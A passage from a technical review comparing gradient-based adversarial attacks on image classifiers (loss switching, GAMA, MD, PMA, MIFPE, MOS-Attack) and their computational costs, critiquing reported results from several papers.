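They also ran the white-box attacks from AutoAttack for 100 steps each. The three-stage attack was stronger on all 15 CIFAR-10 models, by an average of 0.42 points over the best of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on DLR, and FAB. The full AutoAttack ensemble runs DLR and FAB against nine target classes, so this result does not show that the three-stage attack is stronger than the ensemble. Auto-PGD may also be a weaker baseline than its reputation suggests. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that plain PGD was often stronger than Auto-PGD on newer architectures when neither attack's settings were tuned.

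### Which losses to combine, and in which order

Switching from the margin to DLR gains nothing. On all 25 models the result was within 0.06 points of PGD on the margin alone. Antoniou and colleagues put this down to the similarity of the two formulas, and the gradients show why it matters. Write m for the margin and D for the gap in DLR's denominator, so that DLR = m/D. Then

∇DLR = (1/D) · (∇m − (m/D) · ∇D)

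The factor 1/D in the DLR gradient has no effect on signed PGD, so the gradient differs from the margin gradient only in its second term, which vanishes as m approaches zero. DLR therefore gives nearly the same direction on an image that the margin attack has almost broken, where a new direction would be most useful. Both losses also follow the same leading wrong class, whereas cross-entropy gives every wrong class a positive weight and can lead the attack towards a different one.

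The order of the losses also matters. On the CIFAR-10 models, running the margin first and cross-entropy second left robust accuracy 0.40 points higher on average than the recommended reverse order. For DLR and cross-entropy, the difference was 0.49 points. Starting with cross-entropy lets the attack explore several classes while it can still change direction. Cross-entropy is a poor loss to finish on because it can keep rising while the prediction stays correct, whereas a positive margin always means an error. Even in the worse order, each pair did better on every CIFAR-10 model than either of its losses alone.

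### How much comes from continuing the same run

Part of the gain could come simply from using two losses. To test this, Antoniou and colleagues ran 50 steps with cross-entropy and 50 with the margin loss, starting each run from the original image, and counted an image as broken if either run succeeded. They also tried maximising a weighted sum of the two losses for 100 steps. The table shows the average fall in robust accuracy on the 15 CIFAR-10 models, relative to the better single loss with 100 steps.

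| Way of combining cross-entropy and the margin | Average fall (points) |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, the better of two weightings for each model | 0.16 |
| Two separate runs of 50 steps | 0.77 |
| One run that switches after 50 steps | 1.05 |

Separate runs, which did not carry the perturbation over, thus achieved nearly three quarters of the benefit of switching. The remaining 0.28 points came from starting the second stage where the first had ended. This gain was small, but switching beat the separate runs on all 15 models.

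Attacks of almost equal strength can miss different images, which helps explain why two short runs beat one long one. Liu and colleagues compared 500 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with 500 steps of an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's method, using a ResNet-34 with standard adversarial training. Both attacks fooled the classifier on 54.71% of the CIFAR-10 images, PGD alone on another 1.84%, and the other attack alone on another 1.57%.

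The weighted sum did much worse because it is still one loss, with its own poor local peaks, and the attack has no later stage in which to escape them. The two weightings gave cross-entropy either a quarter or three quarters of the weight. Their published labels appear to be swapped, because on the model where cross-entropy trailed the margin by more than six points, the mixture labelled mostly cross-entropy lowered robust accuracy further, to 60.86%, compared with 63.88% for the one labelled mostly margin.

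Antoniou and colleagues also plotted the distance between successive points of the attack on three models. With a single loss, the distance shrank during the run. Signed PGD with a fixed step moves every pixel by the same amount unless the bound stops it, so the distance must have shrunk because more and more pixels were at the edge of their range. At each switch the distance jumped because the new loss moved some of those pixels off the edge. The plots confirm that switching restarts the search, but they cannot show whether the new points are better.

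### GAMA, which fades out a second term

Guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) changes its loss gradually. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, add to a margin loss the squared distance between the classifier's present output and its output on the original image:

L = p_max − p_y + λ · (sum over all classes i of (p_i − c_i)²)

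Here p_i is the probability of class i at the current point, c_i is its probability on the original image, and p_max is the highest wrong-class probability. Both parts of the loss use probabilities, not logits. On CIFAR-10 the weight λ starts at 50 and falls by 2 at every step, so it reaches zero after 25 of the 100 steps. For the remaining 75 steps, the attack maximises only p_max − p_y.

The attack starts by randomly shifting every pixel by +ε or −ε. The step size starts at 2ε and is divided by 10 after 60 steps and again after 85. The formula measures the distance from the original image's output, but the printed pseudocode uses the output at the noisy starting point. In that version, the distance and its gradient are both zero at the first step, so the added term has no effect until the second step.

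The gradient of the added term is

2λ · (sum over all classes i of (p_i − c_i) · ∇p_i)

The distance term weights each class's probability gradient in proportion to how far that probability has already moved. Suppose the original probabilities are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the first class is true, and the attack has reached (0.60, 0.22, 0.18). The margin term weights the three gradients by (−1, 1, 0), which pushes the attack toward the second class. With λ = 50, the distance term adds weights of (−10, 2, 8), for a total of (−11, 3, 8). The attack now pushes mainly toward the third class, which has gained the most probability but is still less likely than the second. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum. They hope to get the variety of a class-by-class attack without a separate run for each class.

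However, the term rewards movement in any direction, including the wrong one. If the random start raises the true class's probability, the early steps can raise it further. This is one reason the term has to disappear before the run ends.

The other part of the rationale is graduated optimisation, which means climbing a smoother function first and turning it gradually into the real one. Sriramanan and colleagues illustrate it with

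f(x) = 1 − x(x − 2)(x + 1)²

This function has a low peak of height 1 at x = −1 and a high peak of about 5.8 at x = 1.37. A climb in small steps from x = −2 stops at the low peak. Adding (x + 2)² removes that peak and leaves a single one at about x = 1.70. As the weight on the added term falls to zero, the peak moves back to 1.37 and the climb follows it. The analogy is imperfect because the example adds a distance between inputs, while GAMA uses a distance between outputs, which need not be smooth. The direct evidence that GAMA's added term smooths the loss is a plot of the loss surface for one network, trained on one-step attacks.

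In single runs of 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 models, GAMA reduced robust accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points more than the strongest of PGD, FAB, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy or DLR loss. It also came within 0.4 points of an attack that targets each of the top five wrong classes separately, which needs five runs. On the TRADES network, Sriramanan and colleagues alternated GAMA with attacks on single target classes over 20 restarts and reduced robust accuracy to 53.01%, compared with 53.07% for Gowal and colleagues' far longer MultiTargeted attack.

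Another experiment on the TRADES network added the parts of GAMA one at a time, again with 100 steps and one run:

| Attack | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| PGD, margin between logits | 54.19 |
| PGD, margin between probabilities | 53.94 |
| With the distance term at a constant weight | 53.73 |
| Full GAMA, with the fading weight | 53.29 |

Adding the distance term with a constant weight gained 0.21 points, and the full attack gained another 0.44. In runs of ten steps, the constant-weight term gave no benefit. Fading the weight therefore seems to matter more than the term itself. The random start may also explain some of the gain in the last row, since Sriramanan and colleagues credit it with part of the improvement.

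### The dispute over what makes these attacks work

Ma and colleagues attribute MD's success to rebalancing the two terms of the margin loss. Sriramanan and colleagues attribute GAMA's benefit to the distance term. Antoniou and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for both, that changing the loss during a run helps regardless of which losses are used. All three of their own losses contain several logits and could suffer from imbalanced gradients. They argue that if an attack using only such losses can beat MD, rebalancing may not explain MD's success. They are more tentative about GAMA and call for further experiments.

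The evidence is a comparison on the 15 CIFAR-10 models in which the three-stage attack used each rival's step-size schedule. It beat MD on 13 models and lost on two. The reported average advantage of 0.15 points covers only the 13 wins. Over all 15 models, the average is 0.12 points, or about 12 images in 10,000. With five restarts, the three-stage attack won on 12 models, tied on one and lost on two, and its average advantage was 0.10 points.

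The three-stage attack beat GAMA on 11 models, tied on two and lost on two, lowering robust accuracy by an average of 0.13 points more. More than half of that advantage comes from one model, trained with geometry-aware reweighting of the training images, where GAMA left 60.72% robust accuracy and the three-stage attack left 59.62%. Plain PGD on the margin left 60.40% on the same model, so GAMA's extra term can weaken the attack.

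The comparison with MD was also slightly uneven. Antoniou and colleagues' appendix describes MD with a first stage of 50 steps, although MD's designers recommend 20 and found 50 weaker. A single run of MD tries only one of the two terms. Because the borrowed schedule resets the step size to 2ε at the start of every stage, the three-stage attack made three large-step searches, while MD made two. Any of these differences could explain the three-stage attack's advantage of 12 images.

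More seriously, Antoniou and colleagues tested the rebalancing explanation only on models where there was the least improvement to explain. Their 15 models do not include Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral or Sense, the four defences on which Ma and colleagues found the clearest signs of imbalance. In Ma and colleagues' preprint, MD beat the best of four other single attacks (FAB was not among them) by 2.7 to 6.4 points on these defences, compared with 0.5 to 1.7 points on the nine most robust models.

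Earlier results from Ma and colleagues suggest that each side may be right about different models. On Adv-Interp, removing MD's second stage, and with it the change of loss, reduced its 28-point advantage over PGD by only 0.65 points. The rest of the advantage must come from the single term, the large steps or both. Reversing the stages was worse than not switching at all.

On the preprint's network with standard adversarial training, each term alone was a weaker objective than the full margin, so the margin did not misdirect the attack as it did on Adv-Interp. MD still left robust accuracy 0.62 points lower than the best of the four other attacks in the preprint. Rebalancing does not explain that gain well. A change of direction during the run is a more natural explanation, though MD's larger steps may also have helped.

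Antoniou and colleagues' own experiment with separate runs also complicates their account. If most of the gain from two losses remains when each starts afresh in its own run, the losses help because they fail on different images, and switching is mainly a way to use both with less computation.

### Evidence since then

In the largest later comparison, Xie and colleagues ran both attacks for 100 steps on 29 leading models. On every model, switching beat PGD with the cross-entropy, DLR or margin loss. Its average advantage over the best of the three was about 0.9 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet, similar to the gains Antoniou and colleagues found on older models.

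Against MD the result was close to a draw:

| Dataset | MD stronger | Switching stronger | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 8 | 0 |

Robust accuracy under MD was lower by an average of only 0.01 points. One of the two CIFAR-10 wins for switching probably comes from a misprint. The table lists MD at 66.68% on that model and switching at 66.35%, but it also lists Xie and colleagues' own attack at 66.24%, with a gap of 0.04 points to its closest rival. That gap fits an MD figure of 66.28%, which would beat switching.

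This removes the main support for the claim that whole losses work better than single terms. It does not restore the rebalancing explanation, because none of the 29 models is known to have strongly imbalanced gradients. Two attacks based on different theories produced almost the same result on ordinary robust models, as one would expect if both benefit from changing the objective.

In the same data, Xie and colleagues' own attack, the probability version of MD, left robust accuracy 0.4 to 0.8 points lower on all 29 models than Auto-PGD did with the undivided probability margin. Auto-PGD also takes large early steps, so those steps are unlikely to be the whole reason for the difference.

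Replacing signed steps with the Adam optimiser weakened switching by 0.7 to 1.2 points on six models, much less than it weakened MD. With Adam, switching became the strongest of the eight attacks that Xie and colleagues tried, though all eight worked better with signed steps.

The SDM attack of Liu and colleagues extends the idea to five stages, which it can repeat in cycles. Each stage after the first raises the leading wrong class while pushing down the class in second, third, fourth or fifth place. A 100-step run has two cycles, with ten steps in each stage.

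Their tuning experiments give some evidence about how often an attack should change its loss. With ten steps in total, five stages of two steps fooled the classifier on an average of 3.4 percentage points more images than two stages of five steps. With 50 steps, the results of four arrangements of cycles and stages differed by at most 0.1 points. Very short stages evidently did no harm, contrary to what Antoniou and colleagues feared, although adding stages in SDM also adds new losses. The experiments do not compare SDM with MD, GAMA or loss switching, so they cannot settle the dispute.

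*Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) supports the premise behind switching, that no single loss is reliably best. It compared four losses in attacks that limit both the total perturbation and the change at each location. With the paper's method for allocating the perturbation, a different loss was strongest on each dataset: the margin on CIFAR-10, DLR on CIFAR-100 and the probability margin on ImageNet.

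For ordinary adversarially trained models, the choice between MD and switching matters little, and running both is better than choosing one. Xie and colleagues added switching after their own attack on ten CIFAR-10 models. This lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.08 points on nine of them, but by 0.47 points on the tenth, which was a mixture of two classifiers.

None of these comparisons includes the experiment that could decide the dispute. It would run cross-entropy followed by the margin on Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral and Sense, using MD's step sizes, and compare the results with those of MD and the undivided margin on the same schedule. If switching alone explains MD's success, the whole-loss attack should come close to MD's 45% on Adv-Interp. If rebalancing is what matters there, the result should stay well above 45%, because both of the attack's losses contain the term that steers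 the search in the wrong direction.

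## Alternatives: a better single loss, or several losses at once

Term splitting, class-by-class attacks and loss switching are based on the assumption that no single loss is good enough. An evaluator could instead improve the single loss, or optimise several losses in the same step. If either worked well enough, there would be no need to divide the attack into stages or target classes.

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

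The case for repairing the loss is clearest when the classifier is very confident. Cross-entropy weights each wrong class by its probability, so the whole gradient becomes tiny when the classifier is nearly certain. Signed PGD ignores the gradient's length, but limited numerical precision still makes the gradient disappear in two steps.

The computer calculates the gradient as (p_y − 1)∇z_y plus the sum of p_i∇z_i over the wrong classes. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the total probability of the wrong classes falls below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. With two classes, this happens when the true logit leads by more than about 17. The first term is then zero, and the attack follows only the wrong class's logit. The second term stays nonzero until p_i is too small to store, which happens at a lead of about 87 if the hardware rounds the smallest numbers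 to zero and about 103 if it keeps them.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* gives the logits of a ResNet-20 for two similar marks on ballots. For one they are 18.5 and −18.1, so the wrong class has a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ and some gradient remains. For the other they are 49.2 and −48.6. The probability should be about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computed value is zero, and so is the gradient. The ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks and empty bubbles had zero gradient at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 test images of this kind. None of the networks in the study had a defence, so ordinary training is enough to cause the problem.

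The next table shows robust accuracy in per cent under Auto-PGD for three of the study's networks. CaiT is a vision transformer.

| Network and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Margin | 100 | 99.5 | 50.0 | 0 |
| ResNet-20, clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 64.4 |
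| | Margin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CaiT, clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 100 | 50.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| | Margin | 100 | 50.0 | 9.2 | 0 |

At a bound of 255/255, the attack can change any image into any other, so the 100% and 64.4% in the last column are certainly false. The results for the two losses agree on CaiT, as they should with two classes when the gradients are intact. A random start is not a reliable fix, because the gradient can still be zero at later steps.

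The margin loss contains no exponentials, so it fixes this fault completely, and splitting the loss would add nothing. Switching to the margin loss also works on at least one CIFAR-10 model. Yu and colleagues attacked a network trained with a method called neural level sets and measured 79.12% robust accuracy with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the margin loss, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%.

### What scale invariance gives DLR

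The DLR loss of Croce and Hein does not depend on the scale of the logits, so multiplying them all by 50 cannot make its gradient vanish, as it can with cross-entropy. A constant factor would not harm the margin loss either, because it does not change the sign of any gradient.

DLR's invariance matters more when the scale of the logits varies from one input to the next. Suppose an attack moves an image so that its logits shrink from (3, 1, 0.5) to (1.5, 0.5, 0.25), where the first class is the true one. The margin loss rises from −2 to −1, even though shrinking the logits in proportion cannot change the predicted class. DLR is −0.8 at both points, so an attack that maximises it gains nothing from the move. A defence that lowers its confidence on perturbed images could therefore misdirect an attack that uses the margin loss, but not one that uses DLR.

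DLR needs a third-largest logit, so it is undefined for a classifier with two classes. If the second-largest logit were used instead, the denominator would equal the lead of the true class for every correctly classified image, so the loss would be −1 and its gradient would be zero. The ballot study keeps only the numerator and calls the result a modified DLR loss. This is the margin loss, and the table above lists it under that name. Anyone comparing results on two-class problems should check which formula "DLR" refers to.

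### Rescaling the logits at every step

Cross-entropy can have the same protection if the attack rescales the logits first. In 2023 Yu and Xu proposed the MIFPE loss, which divides all the logits by the gap between the two largest. The attack treats this gap as a constant when it computes the gradient. After the division, the largest logit always exceeds the second largest by exactly 1, so overconfidence cannot make the probabilities vanish.

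Yu and colleagues (2025) ask whether 1 is the best lead. They derive an upper bound on the relative error of the gradient while the image is still classified correctly. For a lead of t, the bound is smallest where

t · (1 − p_y)

is largest, with p_y computed from the rescaled logits. A larger t lengthens the gradient through the first factor and shortens it through the second. With two classes the expression becomes t/(1 + e^t), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28. At t = 1 it already reaches 97% of that peak, so there is little left to gain. Their improved loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes the best t at every step, and on 15 CIFAR-10 models it lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points more than MIFPE.

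Both losses produce strong attacks for the compute they use. With 100 steps, T-MIFPE came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 14 of the 15 models. On the other, a network trained with max-margin adversarial training, it left robust accuracy 7.3 points higher than AutoAttack did. With the same step sizes and momentum, T-MIFPE also beat the margin loss on 14 models, by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

Rounding error cannot explain that advantage, because the margin loss does not suffer from vanishing probabilities. The advantage more likely comes from how rescaling changes the weight each wrong class receives. When the input is far from being misclassified, MIFPE spreads its weight over several wrong classes, as cross-entropy does. As the attack closes the gap between the top two logits, dividing by that gap stretches all the other differences, and the leading wrong class receives nearly all the weight,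 as it does in the margin loss. This shift happens without switching losses. An evaluator who suspects rounding error on a particular model can repeat the cross-entropy attack in 64-bit arithmetic. Yu and colleagues do not report that test.

On leading models, MIFPE makes term splitting almost unnecessary. Xie and colleagues ran PGD with MIFPE and MD for 100 steps each, and the results differed by less than 0.3 points on 27 of 29 models, with MIFPE sometimes ahead. On the other two models, which each mix an accurate classifier with a robust one, MIFPE was weaker by 0.4 and 3.8 points. Neither group tested MIFPE on Adv-Interp, FeaScatter, Bilateral or Sense, where the margin loss misdirects the attack. MIFPE turns into the margin loss near an error, so there is no strong reason to expect it to work on those models.

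### The probability margin

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA), which Xie and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, replaces logits with probabilities in the margin loss:

L = p_max − p_y

Here p_max is the highest wrong-class probability. They describe the loss as new, though GAMA had already used it in 2020 together with its fading distance term. Unlike the logit margin, it has a gradient that involves every class. The derivative of a softmax probability is

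∇p_i = p_i · (∇z_i − S), where S = sum over all j of p_j ∇z_j

Subtracting the derivative for the true class from the one for the leading wrong class gives

∇L = p_max ∇z_max − p_y ∇z_y + (p_y − p_max) · S

The cross-entropy gradient is S − ∇z_y, so S can be replaced by ∇z_y + ∇(cross-entropy). The ∇z_y terms then combine to leave

∇L = p_max · ∇(margin) + (p_y − p_max) · ∇(cross-entropy)

The gradient of the probability margin is thus a weighted sum of the two gradients, with weights that depend on how far p_y exceeds p_max. At the decision boundary, p_y equals p_max, so the second term is zero and only the logit-margin gradient remains, multiplied by p_max.

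With two classes, the cross-entropy gradient is p_max · ∇(margin) and the PMA gradient simplifies to 2 · p_y · p_max · ∇(margin). Signed PGD therefore takes the same steps on either loss unless a factor rounds to zero, so PMA offers no advantage on two-class problems.

With more classes, the mixture changes during the attack. The table shows the weight each loss gives the trailing wrong class, as a percentage of the weight it gives the leading wrong class. The first class is the true one, and the second row is much closer to a misclassification.

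| Logits | Cross-entropy | MIFPE | Probability margin | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0.5) | 61 | 78 | 25 | 0 |
| (1.2, 1, 0.5) | 61 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The probability margin gives a trailing class at most half the relative weight that cross-entropy would. Like MIFPE, it concentrates on the leading class as the attack nears success, so in principle it could replace loss switching.

In practice it does this only in part. With Auto-PGD, the probability margin gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR or the logit margin on all 29 models. Its average lead over the best of them was 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.2 on ImageNet. But switching between whole losses still beat PGD on the undivided probability margin on 28 of the 29 models, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. With Auto-PGD, MIFPE was also stronger than the probability margin on 27 models. The exceptions were again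 the two mixtures, where MIFPE was weaker by 1.2 and 3.2 points.

Like cross-entropy, the probability margin has a gradient that vanishes on a very confident classifier, because both parts of the gradient shrink with the wrong-class probabilities. This probably explains why GAMA, which is built on the same loss, left the neural level sets model with 79.69% robust accuracy. Cross-entropy did about as badly, while the logit margin left nearly 40 points less. Xie and colleagues tested no model of this kind. An evaluator who uses PMA on an unfamiliar network should also run the logit margin.

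### What the two stages of PMA do

Xie and colleagues' PMA combines a new loss, the probability margin, with MD's two-stage procedure, keeping MD's step sizes and its alternation between restarts. The first stage, about 25 of the 100 steps, maximises either −p_y or p_max, and the second maximises p_max − p_y.

The main results use only one restart, which as printed begins with −p_y. Signed steps on −p_y are the same as signed steps on cross-entropy, so the attack switches losses, spending a quarter of the run on cross-entropy and the rest on the probability margin. The results do not test starting with p_max.

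PMA is therefore poor evidence for or against splitting the margin by term. But its terms avoid one difficulty with MD's, because adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves p_max and −p_y unchanged.

The staged attack SDM effectively uses the same pair of losses as PMA. It starts with −p_y, and *Sequential Difference Maximization* defines the next loss as p_max − p_y divided by the sum of 10⁻¹⁰ and the gap between p_max and the second-largest probability. While the image is still classified correctly, p_max is the second-largest probability, so the gap is zero and the loss is the probability margin times 10¹⁰. This factor doesn't affect signed steps, so with them SDM's losses differ from PMA's only from the third stage on, when SDM starts to push down lower-ranked classes.

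Xie and colleagues also tried weighting p_max by 0.5 to 1.5 while leaving p_y unchanged. On six leading models, the best weighting lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 points with PGD and 0.02 with PMA, compared with equal weights. If one term had been dominating the other, some weighting should have helped much more, so this result agrees with the other signs that imbalanced gradients are a minor problem on such models.

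### PMA against other attacks

PMA was the strongest single attack on all 29 models. At the same 100 steps, it lowered robust accuracy by an average of 0.1 points more than MD on each CIFAR dataset and 0.3 points more on ImageNet. Its margin over loss switching was between 0.05 and 0.64 points. It always came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack, in about 3% of the running time. The article reports that PMA beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 models, but its table shows two wins and a tie.

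Another comparison, with the 100-step versions of two other attacks, contains a copying error. Its table lists the same results for two different models, 71.27% under one attack and 69.39% under the other, so the largest gap in the table, more than five points, is unreliable.

Xie and colleagues recommend supplementing PMA with Auto-PGD runs against nine target classes. This combination, PMA+, uses 1,000 gradient evaluations per image in total. On all 29 models, it gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than the full AutoAttack did. PMA+ can replace AutoAttack on models like these, but it still attacks target classes one by one, so the improved loss has not made that kind of splitting unnecessary.

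They also ran 16 other attacks after PMA on the ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of them, this lowered robust accuracy by 0.10 to 0.28 points relative to PMA alone, and by at most 0.08 points relative to PMA+. On the tenth, a mixture of two classifiers, accuracy fell from 68.43% under PMA to 67.07%, while PMA+ lowered it only to 67.91%. The article's statement that one attack comes within 1% of all 17 is therefore false for this model. The 0.99 points in its table is the difference from AutoAttack. MIFPE was also weakest on mixtures, so there is good reason to try many different losses when evaluating one.

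### The test on a million images

A fast single attack makes larger evaluations practical. Xie and colleagues built CC1M by taking a million images from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. They removed broken links and images without content, then discarded unusual images, using a measure of how isolated each one is among its neighbours.

The CC1M images have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers measured relative robustness, the share of images for which the attack fails to change the model's original prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. For five leading ImageNet models, relative robustness under PMA fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on CC1M, and the ranking of the models changed. PGD on cross-entropy overstated relative robustness on CC1M by 3.6 to 11.9 percentage points compared with PMA.

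Running AutoAttack on the whole set would have taken months, so they compared it with the single attacks on 10,000 randomly chosen images instead:

| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | MD | Loss switching | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 20.66 | 16.68 | 16.68 | 16.54 | 16.30 |
| Mixture | 29.46 | 17.48 | 18.42 | 17.40 | 16.64 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 20.26 | 17.30 | 17.40 | 16.92 | 16.78 |
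| ConvNeXt-L with a modified first layer | 22.76 | 19.02 | 18.20 | 18.00 | 17.58 |
| Swin-B | 22.24 | 16.90 | 16.98 | 16.64 | 16.54 |

The fall from 59% to 19% must come from the kind of image rather than the number, because the table shows that relative robustness is just as low on 10,000 web images as on a million. Xie and colleagues instead present the fall as a gap between small and large evaluations. Many web images probably show nothing that belongs to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and a small perturbation can easily change an arbitrary prediction. With 10,000 images the standard error is about 0.4 points, which is precise enough for most purposes. The experiment does establish that PMA keeps its small advantage over MD and loss switching on unfamiliar images.

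### MOS-Attack: several losses in the same step

*MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises up to eight losses together instead of one. Four are cross-entropy, the margin, DLR and a boosted cross-entropy that also penalises a low probability for the leading wrong class. The other four come from an automated search. Because a fixed weighted sum would itself be a single loss, the attack combines the losses differently.

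For each image, the attack keeps a set of K perturbations, all within the bound. It scores each loss by the perturbation that does best on it, then takes the lowest of these scores as the set's value. Maximising this value means raising whichever loss has the lowest score. One perturbation can target cross-entropy while another targets DLR, and K can be smaller than the number of losses.

Taken literally, this objective would move only one perturbation at a time. Suppose perturbation A scores 2 on the first loss and 0 on the second, while B scores 0 and 1. The best scores are 2 and 1, and the lowest of those is 1, which depends only on B's score on the second loss. Every other score has zero gradient, and the attack can jump back and forth as the lowest score changes. Guo and colleagues therefore replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations:

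max(a, b, …) ≈ μ · log(e^(a/μ) + e^(b/μ) + …)

min(a, b, …) ≈ −μ · log(e^(−a/μ) + e^(−b/μ) + …)

A smaller μ makes them more exact. With μ = 1, the set in the example has a value of 0.95 instead of 1, and every score receives some weight. B's score on the second loss receives 51% of the weight and A's score on the first receives 27%, so both perturbations now move. The attack then runs Auto-PGD on the whole set for 50 steps. Each perturbation needs its own pass through the network at every step, so five perturbations require 250 gradient evaluations.

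Comparing losses in this way only makes sense if they have similar scales. DLR lies between −1 and 0 before an attack succeeds, whereas one of the searched losses is always above 22,000, so in the formula as printed it could never be the lowest and would have no influence. The article normalises the losses for a later analysis but doesn't mention doing so in the attack, so anyone who reimplements it should rescale them first.

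### What MOS-Attack achieved

MOS-Attack, using eight losses and five perturbations, fooled each of 17 models on 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more of the images than Auto-PGD did using cross-entropy and five restarts. This baseline is weak, since most of the better single losses also beat cross-entropy by a percentage point or more.

A stricter baseline ran Auto-PGD once with each of the eight losses. MOS-Attack did better on ten models and worse on seven, never by more than 0.2 points. The article describes this baseline as an aggregate of the eight runs but also labels each result with the strongest loss. If each result comes from that loss alone, a single 50-step run with one loss did about as well as the whole multi-loss attack.

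Guo and colleagues cite loss switching but report no comparison with it or with AutoAttack. Four of their CIFAR-10 models appear to be ones that Xie and colleagues also tested, which allows a rough comparison. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent and identifies each model by its architecture and accuracy on unaltered images.

| Model | MOS-Attack | Loss switching | PMA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
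| WideResNet-28-10 (92.44) | 67.51 | 67.46 | 67.33 | 67.31 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (92.23) | 66.90 | 66.94 | 66.80 | 66.59 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (91.10) | 66.08 | 66.03 | 65.95 | 65.89 |
| WideResNet-70-16 (88.74) | 66.49 | 66.35 | 66.24 | 66.14 |

MOS-Attack and loss switching performed almost equally well, although MOS-Attack used 250 gradient evaluations per image and loss switching used 100. PMA and AutoAttack were stronger on all four.

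The choice of losses seems to matter more than optimising them together. Guo and colleagues tested a version of their attack with only cross-entropy, the margin and DLR on four models. With one perturbation, it fooled the classifier slightly less often than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy alone. On one model, for example, it succeeded on 31.19% of images, compared with 31.43% for Auto-PGD. When they combined three of the searched losses instead, the success rate on that model rose to 33.51%, the same as with all eight losses and five perturbations. However, Antoniou and colleagues had used cross-entropy, the margin and DLR one after another and beaten every single-loss attack on all their models.

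Guo and colleagues also examined which losses each useful perturbation raised. On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of these perturbations came close to the best value for all eight losses at once, as did 57.8% on ImageNet. They conclude that the losses rarely conflict, which explains why a single perturbation does nearly as well as several. This finding also weakens the case for a method designed to balance conflicting objectives.

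MOS-Attack could replace separate runs if one set of perturbations found every error that those runs find. With eight perturbations, it used a fifth of the computation of 40 Auto-PGD runs, five with each loss, and its success rate was only 0.1 to 0.3 points lower. None of those runs targeted a chosen class, however, so the experiment does not show that MOS-Attack can replace a class-by-class attack.

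### Searched losses and composite attacks

Xia, Li and Li obtained the four searched losses by having a program look for formulas that approximate the misclassification error more closely. Guo and colleagues found one of these losses to be the strongest of the eight on every model. Two of the four do not contain the true class. One of these two rewards a low value for the largest probability, and the other rewards raising the remaining probabilities towards it.

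Such a loss can drive an attack because the largest probability on a correctly classified image belongs to the true class, and lowering it moves the image towards the decision boundary. Beyond the boundary, the same loss pulls the image back towards a tie between classes, so an attack that returned the point with the highest loss could discard an error it had already found.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao et al., 2021) automates the choice of whole attacks by searching for sequences of existing ones, each of which continues from the perturbation left by the last. This is an older and broader form of loss switching, in which the step rule can change along with the loss. The method automates how a run is split into stages, so it does not support removing the stages.

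## What splitting gains and what it costs in computation

An evaluator can use extra computation for more restarts, more target classes or more losses. How much each lowers the measured robust accuracy varies greatly between models, so the evaluator has to weigh the gains against the number of gradient evaluations.

### Counting gradient evaluations

A 100-step run takes 100 gradient evaluations per image, whether or not the loss changes. Five restarts take 500, and nine class-by-class runs take 900.

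AutoAttack is harder to count. It runs Auto-PGD once on cross-entropy, then runs both Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss and FAB against nine wrong classes. Croce and Hein use 100 iterations for each run, which makes 1,900 gradient evaluations in all. FAB also makes a second forward pass at every step. The fourth attack, Square, needs no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 forward passes. An image that survives all four attacks therefore takes 1,900 backward passes and about 7,800 forward passes. (The figure of 4,900 steps given earlier presumably rests on a different way of counting.)

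The average image takes fewer than the full 900 gradient evaluations, because a sensible implementation skips images the network already misclassifies and stops working on an image once an attack has broken it. Suppose a network classifies 89.7% of unaltered images correctly and 59.6% after nine class-by-class runs of 100 evaluations each. The images that survive every run add 0.596 × 900, or about 536 evaluations, to the average. If the first run breaks all of the other 30.1% that were initially classified correctly, they add at most 30, bringing the average to about 566.

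Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, counted the passes AutoAttack made. On a CIFAR-10 network with 67.73% robust accuracy, it averaged 5,344 forward and 1,322 backward passes per image. Images that no attack broke account for 1,287 of those backward passes, so dropping broken images saves least on the most robust models. AutoAttack took 114.6 and 177.0 hours on one V100 GPU for the top two CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard.

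Inefficient code can double the number of backward passes. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) found implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack that compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. Subtracting the logits first gives the same gradient with one backward pass.

### One ordinary model under seven attacks

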